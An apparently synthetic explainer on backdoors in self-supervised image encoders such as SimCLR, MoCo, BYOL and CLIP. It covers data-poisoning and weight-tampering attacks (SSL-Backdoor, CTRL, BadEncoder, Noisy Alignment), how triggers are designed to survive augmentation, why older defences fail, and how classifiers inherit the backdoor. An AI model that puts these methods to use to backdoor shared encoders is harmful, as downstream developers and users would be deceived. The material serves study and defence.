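# Detecting and removing backdoors in self-supervised image encoders

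## Self-supervised image encoders and what a backdoor in one is

An image encoder is a neural network that turns a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar pictures get similar lists. Training an encoder is expensive, but one encoder can be used for many tasks, such as classifying traffic signs, searching a photo collection, or matching pictures to captions, so developers tend to train it once and reuse it. Self-supervised training methods need no human labels, so developers can train on whatever images they can collect. OpenAI trained CLIP, a paired encoder for images and text, on 400 million image-text pairs from the Internet (Jia, Liu and Gong, *BadEncoder*, 2021).

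A training set of 400 million images is too large to check by eye, and few people who build on an encoder trained it themselves. An attacker can exploit either fact to plant a backdoor, a deliberate fault that has no effect until a chosen pattern appears in the image. Jia and colleagues tampered with an encoder and then trained a traffic-sign classifier on its embeddings. The classifier was about as accurate on ordinary signs as one built on the untouched encoder (82.27% against 81.84%). When a small white square was added to the bottom right corner of the test images, the classifier labeled 98.64% of them as priority signs.

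### Learning from unlabelled pictures

Without labels, the training signal has to come from the images themselves. A common method randomly alters one image twice and trains the network to give the two altered copies similar embeddings. The standard example is SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020). *Understanding Self-supervised Contrastive Learning through Supervised Objectives* (2025) still uses it as the main case because so many later algorithms refer back to it.

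SimCLR draws a batch of *N* pictures and makes two copies of each by random cropping, colour distortion and blurring, which gives 2*N* copies. The encoder *f* turns each copy into an embedding *h*. A small second network, the projection head *g*, turns *h* into a shorter vector *z*, and the loss compares these *z* vectors. For two copies *i* and *j* of the same picture it is

$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{2N} \mathbb{1}_{[k \neq i]} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

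Here sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. The temperature τ is a positive number that controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. The symbol 𝟙 equals 1 when *k* differs from *i* and 0 otherwise, so the sum leaves out the comparison of a copy with itself. The denominator includes the true partner *j* and the 2(*N* − 1) copies of other pictures, which are called negatives. Training adjusts *f* and *g* to reduce the average loss over all matching pairs, taken in both orders.

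In a batch of two pictures, a cat and a dog, with τ = 0.5, one cat copy might have similarity 0.9 with the other cat copy, and 0.1 and −0.2 with the two dog copies. The three exponentials are exp(1.8) = 6.05, exp(0.2) = 1.22 and exp(−0.4) = 0.67, so the fraction is 6.05/7.94 = 0.76 and the loss is 0.27. If the two cat copies had a similarity of only 0.1, the fraction would fall to 0.39 and the loss would rise to 0.94. Lowering τ to 0.1 in the original case reduces the loss to about 0.0004, so pairs that the network already matches well hardly affect training, and the pairs it still confuses dominate.

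The choice of alterations affects what the network learns. Two crops of one photograph usually share a colour distribution, and Chen and colleagues found that colour histograms alone were enough to tell images apart. They conjecture that a network trained only on crops can match the copies by colour and learn little about what the picture shows, which is why SimCLR also distorts the colours. An attacker can exploit the same weakness, because the loss rewards any feature that two copies share, whether it is the shape of a cat's ears or a patch pasted onto the photograph. After training, developers discard the projection head and keep *f*, because *h* supports classification better than *z* does, by more than 10 percentage points in the 2020 experiments.

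SimCLR takes its negatives from the current batch, so it needs a very large batch to get many of them. A batch of 8,192 images gives 16,382 negatives per pair. MoCo, a slightly older method that He, Fan and colleagues (2019) describe in *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning*, avoids the need for large batches by storing the vectors of recent batches in a queue and comparing each new image with the whole queue. In the main experiments, the queue holds 65,536 vectors, while each batch holds only 256 images. MoCo's loss, InfoNCE, has nearly the same form as SimCLR's, and according to *Temperature-Free Loss Function for Contrastive Learning* (2025) researchers now usually use that name for both.

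Stored vectors become outdated as the network changes. MoCo therefore computes them with a second encoder that changes more slowly than the main one. After each step, the second encoder's new weights are 0.999 times its old weights plus 0.001 times the main encoder's weights. In one comparison, accuracy fell from 59.0% to 55.2% when the factor was 0.9 instead of 0.999, and training failed when the second encoder copied the main encoder's weights at every step.

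*Bootstrap Your Own Latent* (Grill, Strub and colleagues, 2020) introduces BYOL, which trains an encoder without negatives. Without them, an encoder could match all copies perfectly by giving every picture the same vector. In BYOL, an online network receives one altered copy and, through an extra layer block called the predictor, tries to reproduce a target network's output for the other copy. The loss is 2 − 2 × (cosine similarity of prediction and target), so a similarity of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.2. Optimisation changes only the online network, and the target network follows it as a slow moving average. Grill and colleagues never saw the training collapse to a constant vector. They hypothesise that the predictor and the slow target together make the collapsed state unstable, but they do not prove it.

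### What people do with a finished encoder

Researchers usually test an encoder with a linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained on the encoder's embeddings while the encoder stays fixed. On ImageNet, with the same ResNet-50, probes reached 60.6% accuracy for MoCo in 2019, and 69.3% for SimCLR and 74.3% for BYOL in 2020. MoCo rose to 71.1% after its developers changed the image alterations and the projection head, so the gaps are not due only to MoCo's queue or BYOL's lack of negatives.

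Fine-tuning also continues to train the encoder's own weights on labelled examples of the new task. The gain in accuracy over the probe depends on the task. In the SimCLR experiments, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 60.0% to 92.1% on car models, but only from 89.2% to 92.1% on pet breeds. Fine-tuning also adapts encoders to tasks other than classification, such as finding objects in a scene.

Some uses of an encoder need no trained classifier. *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (Feng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) lists similarity search, which finds the stored images whose embeddings are closest to that of a query, and zero-shot classification. In zero-shot classification with an encoder such as CLIP, a text encoder embeds captions like "a photo of a truck", and the image gets the label whose caption embedding is closest to its own. Search, zero-shot classification and linear probes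 all use the embeddings unchanged, so a fault in the embeddings directly affects the result. Fine-tuning changes the encoder's weights, which may also change the fault.

### Triggers, targets and how to count a success

The trigger is the pattern that activates a backdoor. A patch trigger covers a small area, like the white square above, while a whole-image trigger is a faint change spread over the entire picture. The target class is the class the attacker wants triggered images to be assigned to. An attack is called data poisoning if the attacker can only put altered images into the training set, and weight tampering if the attacker trains or modifies the encoder and then distributes it.

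In data poisoning, the poison rate is the share of training images that the attacker has altered. In *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (2021), the attacker alters half the images of one class in ImageNet-100, which has about 127,000 images in 100 classes. This is about 650 images, a poison rate of 0.5%. *Erasing Self-Supervised Learning Backdoor by Cluster Activation Masking* (2023) uses a poison rate of 5% for STL-10, which is half of one of its ten classes. The second rate is ten times the first even though the attacker alters the same proportion of the target class, so poison rates from different datasets are not directly comparable.

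Clean accuracy and attack success rate describe the outcome of a backdoor attack. Clean accuracy is the accuracy on images without the trigger, which the attacker wants to keep the same as it would be with an encoder without a backdoor. Attack success rate is the share of triggered images from other classes that the classifier assigns to the target class. Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, measure it on the ImageNet-100 validation set, which has 50 images per class. They exclude the 50 images that belong to the target class, leaving 4,950. If the classifier assigns 1,980 of those to the target class, the rate is 40%. Both numbers are measured on an encoder and a classifier together, so an encoder alone has no attack success rate. The rate is also undefined when the classifier's task doesn't include the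 target class.

Papers define the attack success rate differently. Jia and colleagues calculate it over all triggered test images, including those that really belong to the target class. STL-10 has ten equally large classes, so a classifier that made no errors would score 10% by this definition. Their clean classifier scored 10.38%, and the backdoored one scored 99.73%.

Their results on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, show that ordinary error can raise the attack success rate. A classifier on the clean encoder put 37.53% of the triggered images into the target class, the digit one. It was right on only 58.50% of normal images, and one was the most common digit. These errors come from hard pictures and lopsided data and do not depend on the trigger, so a success rate means little without the clean encoder's rate for comparison. With the backdoored encoder the rate was 99.14%, still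 far above that baseline.

An adversarial example also differs from a backdoor. To make one, the attacker leaves the model alone and looks for a small change to an image that happens to make an honestly trained model get it wrong. With a backdoor, the attacker puts the weakness in the model, and the same trigger works on nearly every image. NIST, the US standards institute, accordingly lists evasion (attacks on a finished model through its inputs) separately from poisoning in its taxonomy of attacks.

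Feng and colleagues measured the difference by stamping the same trigger on 1,024 random pictures from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In a clean encoder, the trigger raised the average cosine similarity between the pictures' embeddings from 0.22 to 0.29, so the embeddings were still distinct. In a backdoored encoder, it raised the average from 0.24 to 0.99, so the embeddings were nearly identical whatever the pictures showed.

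These figures make the border look sharper than it is. *DEFUSE* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2026) mentions an attack, BadCLIP, whose trigger is adversarial noise. A clean encoder will also give unrelated pictures similar embeddings if the pictures are changed enough. Feng and colleagues claim only that this takes a much larger change than in a backdoored encoder.

### What a defender holds, and what is missing

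The owner of the training images is in the strongest position. An owner can train a throwaway encoder on the suspect images, use it to look for odd ones, remove them, and train again. The owner can also inspect the flagged images and trace where they came from. Tejankar and colleagues assume an owner who knows neither the trigger nor the target class, and who has no labels and no images known to be clean. This owner must find perhaps 650 altered images among 127,000.

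Someone who downloads a finished encoder has the weights but at most a small sample of the training set. The weights may come from a dishonest provider, or from a third party who tampered with an honest provider's encoder and republished it. The recipient can run any image through the network and compute how each pixel affects the embedding, and so can search for a trigger by optimisation. The recipient has to decide whether to use, repair or reject the encoder as a whole.

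Many encoders never leave the provider's servers. Customers send images to a paid service and get embeddings back, so an operator who builds on the service sees only the images and their embeddings. The operator cannot repair the encoder, but can hold back a suspicious image before the classifier acts on it. Chen and colleagues' *DEFUSE* assumes a similar setting, in which the defender knows nothing about the training data or the attack and has to judge each input. The defender may use public resources, including the image generator Stable Diffusion, the independently trained encoder DINOv2 and large image collections from the Internet. Owners and recipients can also screen inputs this way, so everyone can use a defence that needs only embeddings, though it relies on the least evidence.

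None of the three can count on having labels, which most defences for ordinary classifiers depend on. Activation Clustering, for instance, needs classes because it splits the images of each class into two groups by the network's internal responses and flags a class that splits unevenly. For each of a classifier's labels, Neural Cleanse finds the smallest pattern that pushes other images into that label, and it flags a label if the pattern is unusually small. An encoder outputs a vector, so it has no labels to test this way.

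Training a classifier on an encoder and scanning the classifier can miss a backdoor in the encoder. Feng and colleagues tested this with a backdoored encoder whose target was a picture of the digit one from SVHN. They used Neural Cleanse, which reports a backdoor when its score exceeds 2. The score was 2.18 for a classifier trained on SVHN, but 1.23 for one trained on STL-10 and 1.49 for one trained on traffic signs, where the digit does not occur. The scan therefore detected the backdoor only narrowly, and only for a defender who had already guessed the attacker's task. Jia and colleagues had earlier found that Neural Cleanse missed their backdoored classifiers.

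Another approach, MNTD, trains a detector on thousands of clean and backdoored models, but making those models takes too much computing time. Feng and colleagues put the time to make one backdoored encoder at 48 hours. MNTD requires 2,048 of them, which would take about eleven years on a single machine, not counting the clean half of the collection.

So a defence for encoders needs a substitute for labels, and one candidate is clusters. Embeddings of images from the same class tend to lie close together even when the encoder was trained without class names, so Tejankar and colleagues treat each cluster of training images as a rough class.

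## How a backdoor gets into an encoder

An attacker can backdoor an ordinary classifier by adding a trigger to training pictures of anything and labelling them all as the target class. Without labels to falsify, someone poisoning an unlabelled training set has to rely on the training method to link the trigger with the target class, and can influence it only through what the pictures show. An attacker who holds the encoder can instead tamper with its weights, training the link into it directly.

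### A patch that becomes a feature

Saha, Tejankar and colleagues introduced an early poisoning attack, which later papers call SSL-Backdoor, in *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (2021). The attacker pastes a small coloured patch at random positions on half the images of one class, for example Rottweilers. Training compares two altered copies of each image. The dog may look different in each, with an ear in one crop and a paw in the other, but the patch looks nearly the same wherever it appears. Saha and colleagues hypothesise that the encoder learns to detect the patch because this is an easy way to match the copies. Since the patch appears only with Rottweilers, the encoder comes to use it as one of the features for grouping them. Adding the patch to a photograph of a laptop then moves that image's embedding towards those of the Rottweilers.

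Another possible explanation is that the encoder learns to tie the patch to the dog by matching a crop that contains the patch with one that shows only the dog. Saha and colleagues tested this by letting the patch appear in only one of the two crops. With MoCo v2, a revised version of MoCo, the resulting classifier wrongly put an average of 52 patched images into the target class, compared with 461 for the normal attack and 23 for a clean encoder. In this setting, at least, the attack needed the patch in both crops.

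The 461 errors are out of 4,950 validation images from other classes of ImageNet-100, a success rate of about 9%. At the same poison rate of 0.5%, the average success rate was about 29% for BYOL and 17% for MSF, a method that also pulls each image towards its nearest neighbours. These averages cover ten pairs of target class and trigger, and the results varied widely between pairs. For example, BYOL's rate was 6% when the target was vacuum cleaners and 74% when it was gas masks. MoCo v2's rate reached 34% when the attacker poisoned 1% of the data, and at 0.05% the encoder behaved almost like a clean one.

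The poison had little effect on two older training methods, Jigsaw and RotNet. Jigsaw trains a network to put the pieces of an image in order, and RotNet trains it to tell how far an image has been rotated, so neither compares two copies of one image. The attack's success rate stayed near 1% for both. Saha and colleagues take this as support for their hypothesis, but the evidence is weak because classifiers built on these encoders were right on only about 20% of clean images, compared with 50% to 62% for the other three methods. The encoders may have learned little about the patch because they learned little about images in general.

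### A trigger that survives the alterations

If a random crop cuts the trigger patch out of a poisoned image, the encoder learns nothing about the trigger from that crop. *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2023) showed that SSL-Backdoor did no better than chance when its patch was pasted in a fixed corner, where crops often miss it. The paper's own attack, CTRL, uses a trigger that covers the whole image. It slightly strengthens certain frequencies in the picture's colours, which adds a faint repeating pattern that people can't see. Any crop contains some of this pattern, and the pattern also survives the usual colour distortions.

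Li and colleagues explain the link to the target class with a simplified model. Let *x* be a clean image of the target class, *r* the trigger and *x*\* the image with the trigger added. Suppose that the embedding of *x*\* is a mixture, (1 − α)*f*(*x*) + α*f*(*r*), where α is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the trigger's share. Training increases the similarity between *x*\* and its other altered copy, marked with a plus sign:

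$$f(x_*)^\top f(x_*^+) = (1-\alpha)^2 f(x)^\top f(x^+) + \alpha^2 f(r)^\top f(r^+) + \alpha(1-\alpha)\left[f(x)^\top f(r^+) + f(r)^\top f(x^+)\right]$$

The first term is ordinary learning, which gives two copies of the dog similar embeddings. The second does the same for two copies of the trigger. The bracket grows only if the trigger's embedding becomes similar to the dog's, so the same training step that matches the copies also associates the trigger with the class. As a result, triggered images overlap with genuine target-class images in embedding space, which Li and colleagues call "entanglement".

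The bracket has a weight of 0.25 when α is 0.5, but only 0.09 when α is 0.1 or 0.9. A trigger therefore binds weakly to the class if it is very faint or if it obscures the picture. The model relies on embeddings mixing linearly, which is only roughly true of real encoders, so Li and colleagues also measured the effect. For triggered images from all classes, they calculated the share of nearest clean neighbours that belonged to the target class. As they strengthened the trigger, this share rose from 0 to 100% and then fell back to 0. The attack success rate followed the same curve with a delay.

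They also compared CTRL with earlier attacks at a poison rate of 1%. SimSiam, in the last column, is a simpler method related to BYOL. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Attack | Training images | SimCLR | BYOL | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedEncoder | CIFAR-10 | 11.1% | 10.7% | 10.7% |
| SSL-Backdoor | CIFAR-10 | 33.2% | 46.2% | 53.1% |
| SSL-Backdoor | CIFAR-100 | 4.2% | 6.3% | 4.9% |
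| SSL-Backdoor | ImageNet-100 | 10.2% | 7.6% | 5.5% |
| CTRL | CIFAR-10 | 85.3% | 61.9% | 74.9% |
| CTRL | CIFAR-100 | 68.8% | 42.3% | 83.9% |
| CTRL | ImageNet-100 | 20.4% | 37.9% | 39.2% |

CTRL did better throughout, though on ImageNet-100 it still failed on most images. The paper's headline success rate of at least 99% on CIFAR-10 depends on making the trigger much stronger at test time than in the training images. When the trigger was equally strong in both, the rate was 36% in one experiment and 67% in another. The CTRL figures in the table also come from tests with a stronger trigger than in training.

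SSL-Backdoor's 7.6% for BYOL on ImageNet-100 is far below the 29% calculated from Saha and colleagues' counts, even though the poison rate is twice as high. Li and colleagues shrank the images to 64 by 64 pixels, which may explain part of the gap. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking*, retested six poisoning attacks in the same set-up and found SSL-Backdoor highly sensitive to image resolution, and CTRL highly sensitive to both the dataset and the training method. In Li and colleagues' own results, CTRL fell from 85.3% with ResNet-18 to 38.3% with ShuffleNet-V2, a smaller network, although they had described it as insensitive to the encoder's architecture.

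### Attacks that combine pictures

PoisonedEncoder and CorruptEncoder exploit cropping instead of withstanding it. PoisonedEncoder joins a target-class image and another picture into a single image. Two crops of this image may show one picture each, and training then pulls their embeddings together. The attack targets specific pictures chosen in advance, so it scores near chance in the table, which measures success on any triggered picture. CorruptEncoder combines a trigger with an object from the target class, so that one crop often contains the trigger and the other the object. Dai and colleagues found that both attacks depend heavily on the downstream task, and consider them unsuitable for backdooring the encoder itself.

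CorruptEncoder relies on pairs in which only one copy contains the trigger, the same pairing that failed in Saha and colleagues' control test. It probably failed there because both copies came from the same photograph of a dog, so the encoder could match them by the dog and ignore the patch. *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* (2025) presents a newer attack, Noisy Alignment, that avoids this by favouring pairs of crops that don't overlap, because shared content would give the encoder an easier way to match them. Chen, Gui and colleagues report gains in success rate of 1.2% to 45.9% over earlier poisoning attacks on ImageNet-100.

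*Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization* (2024) describes a difficulty for poisoners besides cropping. Training spreads different images apart in embedding space, which can break the link between triggered images and the target class. The paper's attack, BLTO, simulates the victim's training and searches for a trigger that preserves this link. When Dai and colleagues retested BLTO and Noisy Alignment, both worked across datasets and training methods. The low success rates of 2021 are therefore a poor guide to what a poisoner can do now.

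### Tampering with the weights

BadEncoder, the attack by Jia and colleagues behind the priority-sign example, starts from a clean, already trained encoder, which the attacker trains further with two goals. The effectiveness goal is that a classifier built on the encoder should assign any picture containing the trigger to the target class. The utility goal is that such classifiers should stay as accurate as before on ordinary pictures, so that nobody notices the change.

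The attacker can't train towards a label because someone else will build the classifier later, and the attacker has no access to it. Instead, the attacker uses a reference image, an ordinary picture of the target class that might come from the Internet. The tampered encoder is trained to give triggered pictures an embedding close to that of the reference image, while keeping the embeddings of the reference image and ordinary pictures where the clean encoder had them. If the later classifier recognises the reference image as a priority sign, it will probably classify other pictures with nearby embeddings, including the triggered ones, as priority signs too.

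The attack fails if the classifier misclassifies the reference image. Jia and colleagues tried three pictures of trucks with an encoder trained on CIFAR-10 and a classifier for STL-10. One picture gave a success rate of 99.73%, but the other two gave 11.64% and 0.23% because the classifier misclassified those two. Using all three together gave 99.24%, so an attacker can guard against a bad choice by using several pictures. The utility goal of preserving ordinary embeddings also helps the attack. Without it, clean accuracy fell from about 76% to 50%, and the success rate fell to 9% because the weakened classifier no longer recognised the reference image.

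In the opening example, the attack on the traffic-sign classifier succeeded about 99% of the time on the GTSRB dataset, even though the encoder was trained on CIFAR-10, which has no class for traffic signs. A tamperer can thus choose a target that isn't in the original training set, whereas SSL-Backdoor and CTRL tie the trigger to a class that is. The attack also worked on large encoders, with success rates on the same traffic signs of 98.93% for an encoder that Google had trained on ImageNet and 99.33% for CLIP.

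An attacker with full control of an encoder's weights still can't make every trigger work. In *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) replaced BadEncoder's white square with faint triggers that succeed against supervised classifiers, such as a slight warping of the picture or a photo filter, and these did much worse. Self-supervised training teaches an encoder to ignore the alterations used in training, and many faint triggers resemble them. Zhang and colleagues prove that if an ideal encoder gives all altered copies of a picture exactly the same embedding, a trigger that is itself one of those alterations can't move the picture to the target class. Real encoders only approximate this ideal, but triggers that are merely similar to the alterations still have the same problem. Zhang and colleagues then searched for an invisible trigger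 that differs from the alterations and reached an average success rate of 99.09%, so a defender can't assume that a tampered encoder responds to a visible patch.

### Entanglement and the failure of older defences

Defences for supervised classifiers usually look for differences between poisoned images and clean images of the target class. Li, Pang and colleagues argue in *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that these differences largely disappear in contrastive learning, the family of methods that includes SimCLR, MoCo and BYOL. Many of these researchers had also worked on CTRL, and most of their tests use a whole-image trigger like CTRL's.

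In supervised training, they argue, the label ties the trigger to the class, so the network can ignore the rest of the poisoned picture. In contrastive training, the attack needs both the dog, which ties the picture to other dogs, and the trigger, which ties it to other triggered pictures. If so, a trigger that drowns out the dog should ruin the attack, and Li and colleagues found that it does. As they strengthened a whole-image trigger, success against contrastive encoders rose to 100% and then dropped quickly, while success against supervised classifiers stayed near 100%. Enlarging a patch trigger also cut the success rate with SimCLR from 57.0% to 0.1%.

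One consequence is that the loss on poisoned and clean images fell at similar rates in the contrastive encoders. In a supervised network, the loss on poisoned images falls early because the network learns a simple trigger much faster than it learns what dogs look like. Anti-Backdoor Learning, a defence that flags the training images whose loss drops fastest, relies on that early fall, so it works poorly on contrastive encoders. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned and 1% of the images flagged, it caught 92.8% of the poisoned images in the supervised case and 2.4% in the contrastive one. Random flagging would have caught about 1%.

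The other consequence is that poisoned images lie close to clean target-class images in embedding space. Li and colleagues measured this by mixing poisoned images with an equal number of images from each real class, then looking up the nearest neighbours of other, clean target-class images. The entanglement ratio is the share of these neighbours that are poisoned. For MoCo on CIFAR-100 it was about 31%, roughly the same as the share from the target class. In supervised classifiers, poisoned images were no more common among the neighbours than images of an unrelated class. Supervised training only requires poisoned and target-class images to get the same label and doesn't force them together in embedding space.

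Several defences depend on that separation:

- Activation Clustering failed even when Li and colleagues supplied it with class labels. The poisoned class looked less like a mixture of two groups than some clean classes did.
- SCAn, which looks for a class whose embeddings fit two groups better than one, caught 28.0% of the poisoned images at a false alarm rate of 0.5%. It caught 63.0% in the supervised case.
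- Fine-pruning removes neurons that stay quiet on clean images, on the assumption that the backdoor uses them. Removing about 240 neurons ended the supervised attack, but in the contrastive encoders accuracy and attack success fell together.
- STRIP overlays other pictures on an input and flags it if the classifier's answer stays the same. It caught 1.1% of the triggered images at a false alarm rate of 1%, which is no better than chance.

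The evidence is strongest for Anti-Backdoor Learning and fine-pruning, where the same kind of trigger gave opposite results under contrastive and supervised training. It is weaker for SCAn. With patch triggers and a false alarm rate of 2%, SCAn caught 76.7% of the poison under contrastive training and 85.5% under supervised training, so entanglement reduced detection fairly little. The evidence from Neural Cleanse is also mixed. Its average score for the whole-image trigger was below the threshold of 2 under both contrastive training (0.72) and supervised training (1.47), so much of that failure must come from the type of trigger. Patch triggers give a clearer comparison, with average scores of 1.09 under contrastive training and 4.57 under supervised training.

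All these tests concern data poisoning, in which the poisoned pictures show the target class. BadEncoder instead maps triggered pictures to the neighbourhood of one reference image, and the two misclassified trucks show that the classifier can assign this neighbourhood to a class other than the target. The failure of Neural Cleanse against BadEncoder therefore needs a separate explanation.

### How tightly the triggered images cluster

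Weight tampering leaves a dense region, a small area of embedding space that receives triggered pictures of every kind. Chen and colleagues, who designed Noisy Alignment, explain why. Let *u* be the embedding of the reference image, scaled to length 1, and *v* the embedding of a triggered picture. Split *v* into a part that points along *u*, with length *a*, and a remainder *v*⊥ at right angles to it. For positive *a*, the cosine similarity that the attacker wants to increase is

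$$\cos(v,u) = \frac{a}{\sqrt{a^2 + \lVert v_\perp \rVert^2}}$$

The similarity can rise because *a* grows or because the remainder *v*⊥ shrinks. If *a* is 0.8 and the remainder has length 0.6, the similarity is 0.8. If the remainder shrinks to 0.1 and *a* stays the same, the similarity rises to 0.99. The remainder holds whatever distinguishes a triggered panda from a triggered car, so the attack erases those differences as it moves the embeddings towards the target. If two embeddings each have a similarity of 0.99 to *u*, their similarity to each other is at least 0.96, whatever the pictures show.

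SSL-Backdoor and CTRL put no such pressure on pictures from other classes. Their poisoned images all show the target class, so training never has to make the encoder represent a triggered panda as less like a panda. At test time, the panda's own features may outweigh the trigger. Chen and colleagues attribute the gap between poisoning and weight tampering to this, and an experiment supports their explanation. They changed contrastive training only enough to pair triggered pictures of other things with reference images, leaving the form of the loss unchanged, and the attack then succeeded as often as one with full control over training. Noisy Alignment tries to produce the same pairs using poisoned pictures alone, so it should also leave a tighter cluster than the older poisoning attacks.

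Poisoning groups triggered images less tightly than tampering does, but still more tightly than ordinary classes. In a poisoned SimCLR encoder trained on CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues found that triggered images lay much closer to each other than the images of any clean class did. On a scale where 0 is the smallest average distance they measured and 1 the largest, the triggered images were at 0 and every clean class was at 0.56 or above. Dai and colleagues found in 2026 that triggered images cluster densely whatever they originally showed, even when the attack success rate is low. Triggered images can share enough of the trigger's feature to lie close together without reaching the target class. A defence that looks for density can therefore find a poisoned encoder even if its backdoor rarely works. Entanglement doesn't rule this out, because a dense group of images can lie inside a more spread-out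 class.

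## How classifiers built on the encoder inherit the backdoor

A developer who trains a classifier on a backdoored encoder can use clean images and correct labels and still end up with a backdoored classifier. The argument for why this happens has three premises:

1. The classifier receives an image's embedding and nothing else about the image.
2. The trigger gives any image an embedding close to those of the target class.
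3. The classifier has learned from its own clean training data to give embeddings in that area the target label.

If all three conditions hold, the classifier gives triggered images the target label. An encoder *f* and a classifier *g* together assign an image *x* the label *g*(*f*(*x*)). If a triggered image of a bird and an image of a truck have exactly the same embedding, *g* must give them the same label, regardless of its type or training. In practice the two embeddings are only close, so the result also depends on how far the target's embedding lies from the classifier's decision boundaries.

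### A worked example

Suppose an encoder outputs two numbers, (*a*, *b*), and a linear probe sorts photographs into trucks, birds and ships. The probe computes three scores, *a* for truck, *b* for bird and −*a* − *b* for ship, and picks the class with the highest score.

| Photograph | Embedding | Truck score | Bird score | Ship score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | (0.9, 0.2) | 0.9 | 0.2 | −1.1 | truck |
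| Bird | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.1 | 0.9 | −1.0 | bird |
| Ship | (−0.8, −0.5) | −0.8 | −0.5 | 1.3 | ship |
| Bird with trigger | (0.8, 0.3) | 0.8 | 0.3 | −1.1 | truck |
| Ship with trigger | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.9 | 0.1 | −1.0 | truck |

The probe's rule classifies every clean photograph correctly, and the probe's training data did not contain the trigger. The error comes entirely from the last two embeddings.

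The trigger can succeed by moving an image's embedding only part of the way to the target's. On a straight line from the bird's embedding to the truck's, the label changes to "truck" after 53% of the distance, and on the line from the ship's, after 51%. The nearest boundary to the truck's embedding is (0.9 − 0.2)/√2 = 0.49 away, so any embedding closer than that also gets the truck label. Two vectors of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.99 are only 0.14 apart, so a tampered encoder that packs triggered images this tightly around the target keeps them well within that distance. A poisoned encoder that moves some images 40% of the way and others 70% would succeed on only some of them.

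The example assumes that the encoder stays fixed, as fine-tuning it can weaken the backdoor.

The third premise can hold even when the classifier is poor. Jia and colleagues found this in 2021 when they backdoored CLIP's image encoder and left its text encoder unchanged. A zero-shot traffic sign classifier using the backdoored encoder correctly labelled only 29.84% of ordinary images, but it labelled 99.82% of triggered images as stop signs, compared with 1.96% when it used the clean encoder. The attack only needed the classifier to match one reference photograph of a stop sign with the right caption.

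### Tasks that lack the target class

*SSL-Cleanse* (Zheng, Xue and colleagues, 2023) says that any classifier fine-tuned on a backdoored encoder inherits the backdoor. This is nearly right if it means that the trigger disturbs the embeddings in every task. A fixed encoder gives an image the same embedding whoever uses it, so it is only uncertain whether the trigger also works on kinds of images that the attacker didn't use.

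Jia and colleagues used 10,000 food photographs from Food-101 to plant a backdoor in an encoder trained on CIFAR-10. The classifiers built on the encoder had nothing to do with food. The attack success rate was 98.15% for the objects in STL-10, 93.27% for traffic signs and 84.80% for house numbers. When the attacker instead used 10,000 of the encoder's own training images, all three rates were above 98%. The trigger's effect therefore carries over to unfamiliar pictures, with some loss.

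The attacker's chosen label doesn't carry over in the same way. Suppose a second developer uses the encoder from the worked example to tell birds from ships, with no truck class. With the same two scores, the triggered ship gets 0.1 for bird and −1.0 for ship, so the classifier calls it a bird. It also correctly calls the triggered bird a bird. Triggered images get whichever label the classifier assigns to that part of embedding space, and the attacker doesn't control which label that is. This may be enough for an attacker who only wants the classifier to fail, but an attacker who wants a particular wrong answer gets it only by chance.

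The two misclassified truck pictures in the BadEncoder experiments give some evidence for this. When one of them was the reference image, the classifier labelled only about 18 of the 8,000 triggered test images as trucks, so the attack failed by the attacker's own measure. But 800 of those images really were trucks, so the attack must still have made the classifier mislabel at least 780 of them.

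An attacker can target several tasks by planting several backdoors in one encoder. Jia and colleagues gave an encoder three triggers, each with a target class in a different task. The attack success rates were 93.35% for traffic signs and 100% for both house numbers and STL-10.

Developers working on other tasks are unlikely to notice the backdoor. When the target was a priority sign, backdooring the encoder lowered accuracy on clean STL-10 images only from 76.14% to 75.94%. It raised accuracy on house numbers from 58.50% to 68.93%, so a developer choosing by that accuracy would have picked the backdoored encoder. Jia and colleagues suspect that the extra training gave the encoder better features for those cluttered pictures.

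### A target class from outside the training set

Most poisoning experiments test inheritance narrowly, using only classes that the encoder's training set already contained. In 2023 Tejankar and colleagues instead chose a target class from a different dataset, Food-101. They pasted the trigger on all 700 training images of that class and added these to the roughly 127,000 images of ImageNet-100, so the poison made up about 0.5% of the total. They trained a ResNet-18 encoder on the mixture with BYOL, then trained a linear classifier for all 101 Food-101 classes on its embeddings.

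The test set had 50 images per dish, which leaves 5,000 images from outside the target class. With a clean encoder, the classifier put an average of 28 of these into the target class when they carried the trigger. With the poisoned encoder, it put 3,127 there, or 63%. Accuracy on triggered images fell from 39.4% to 12.4%, while accuracy on clean images was 47.6% before and 47.9% after. The averages cover four target dishes:

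| Target dish | Wrongly labelled, clean encoder | Wrongly labelled, poisoned encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Panna cotta | 23 | 2,158 |
| Steak | 24 | 2,596 |
| Chicken curry | 24 | 3,438 |
| Devilled eggs | 41 | 4,317 |

So a poisoner can also target classes that the victim hasn't collected, because the poisoned images can supply them. The attack was at least as strong as the same group's BYOL attacks on ImageNet-100's own classes, which averaged 42%. However, the target classes differ, and those attacks altered only half the images in each class.

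The experiment gave the attacker one advantage, because the 700 poisoned pictures came from the same photographs that the food classifier was later trained on. An attacker who doesn't know the developer's data would have to use other pictures of devilled eggs, which might weaken the link between the trigger and the classifier's devilled eggs class.

### Models that describe images in words

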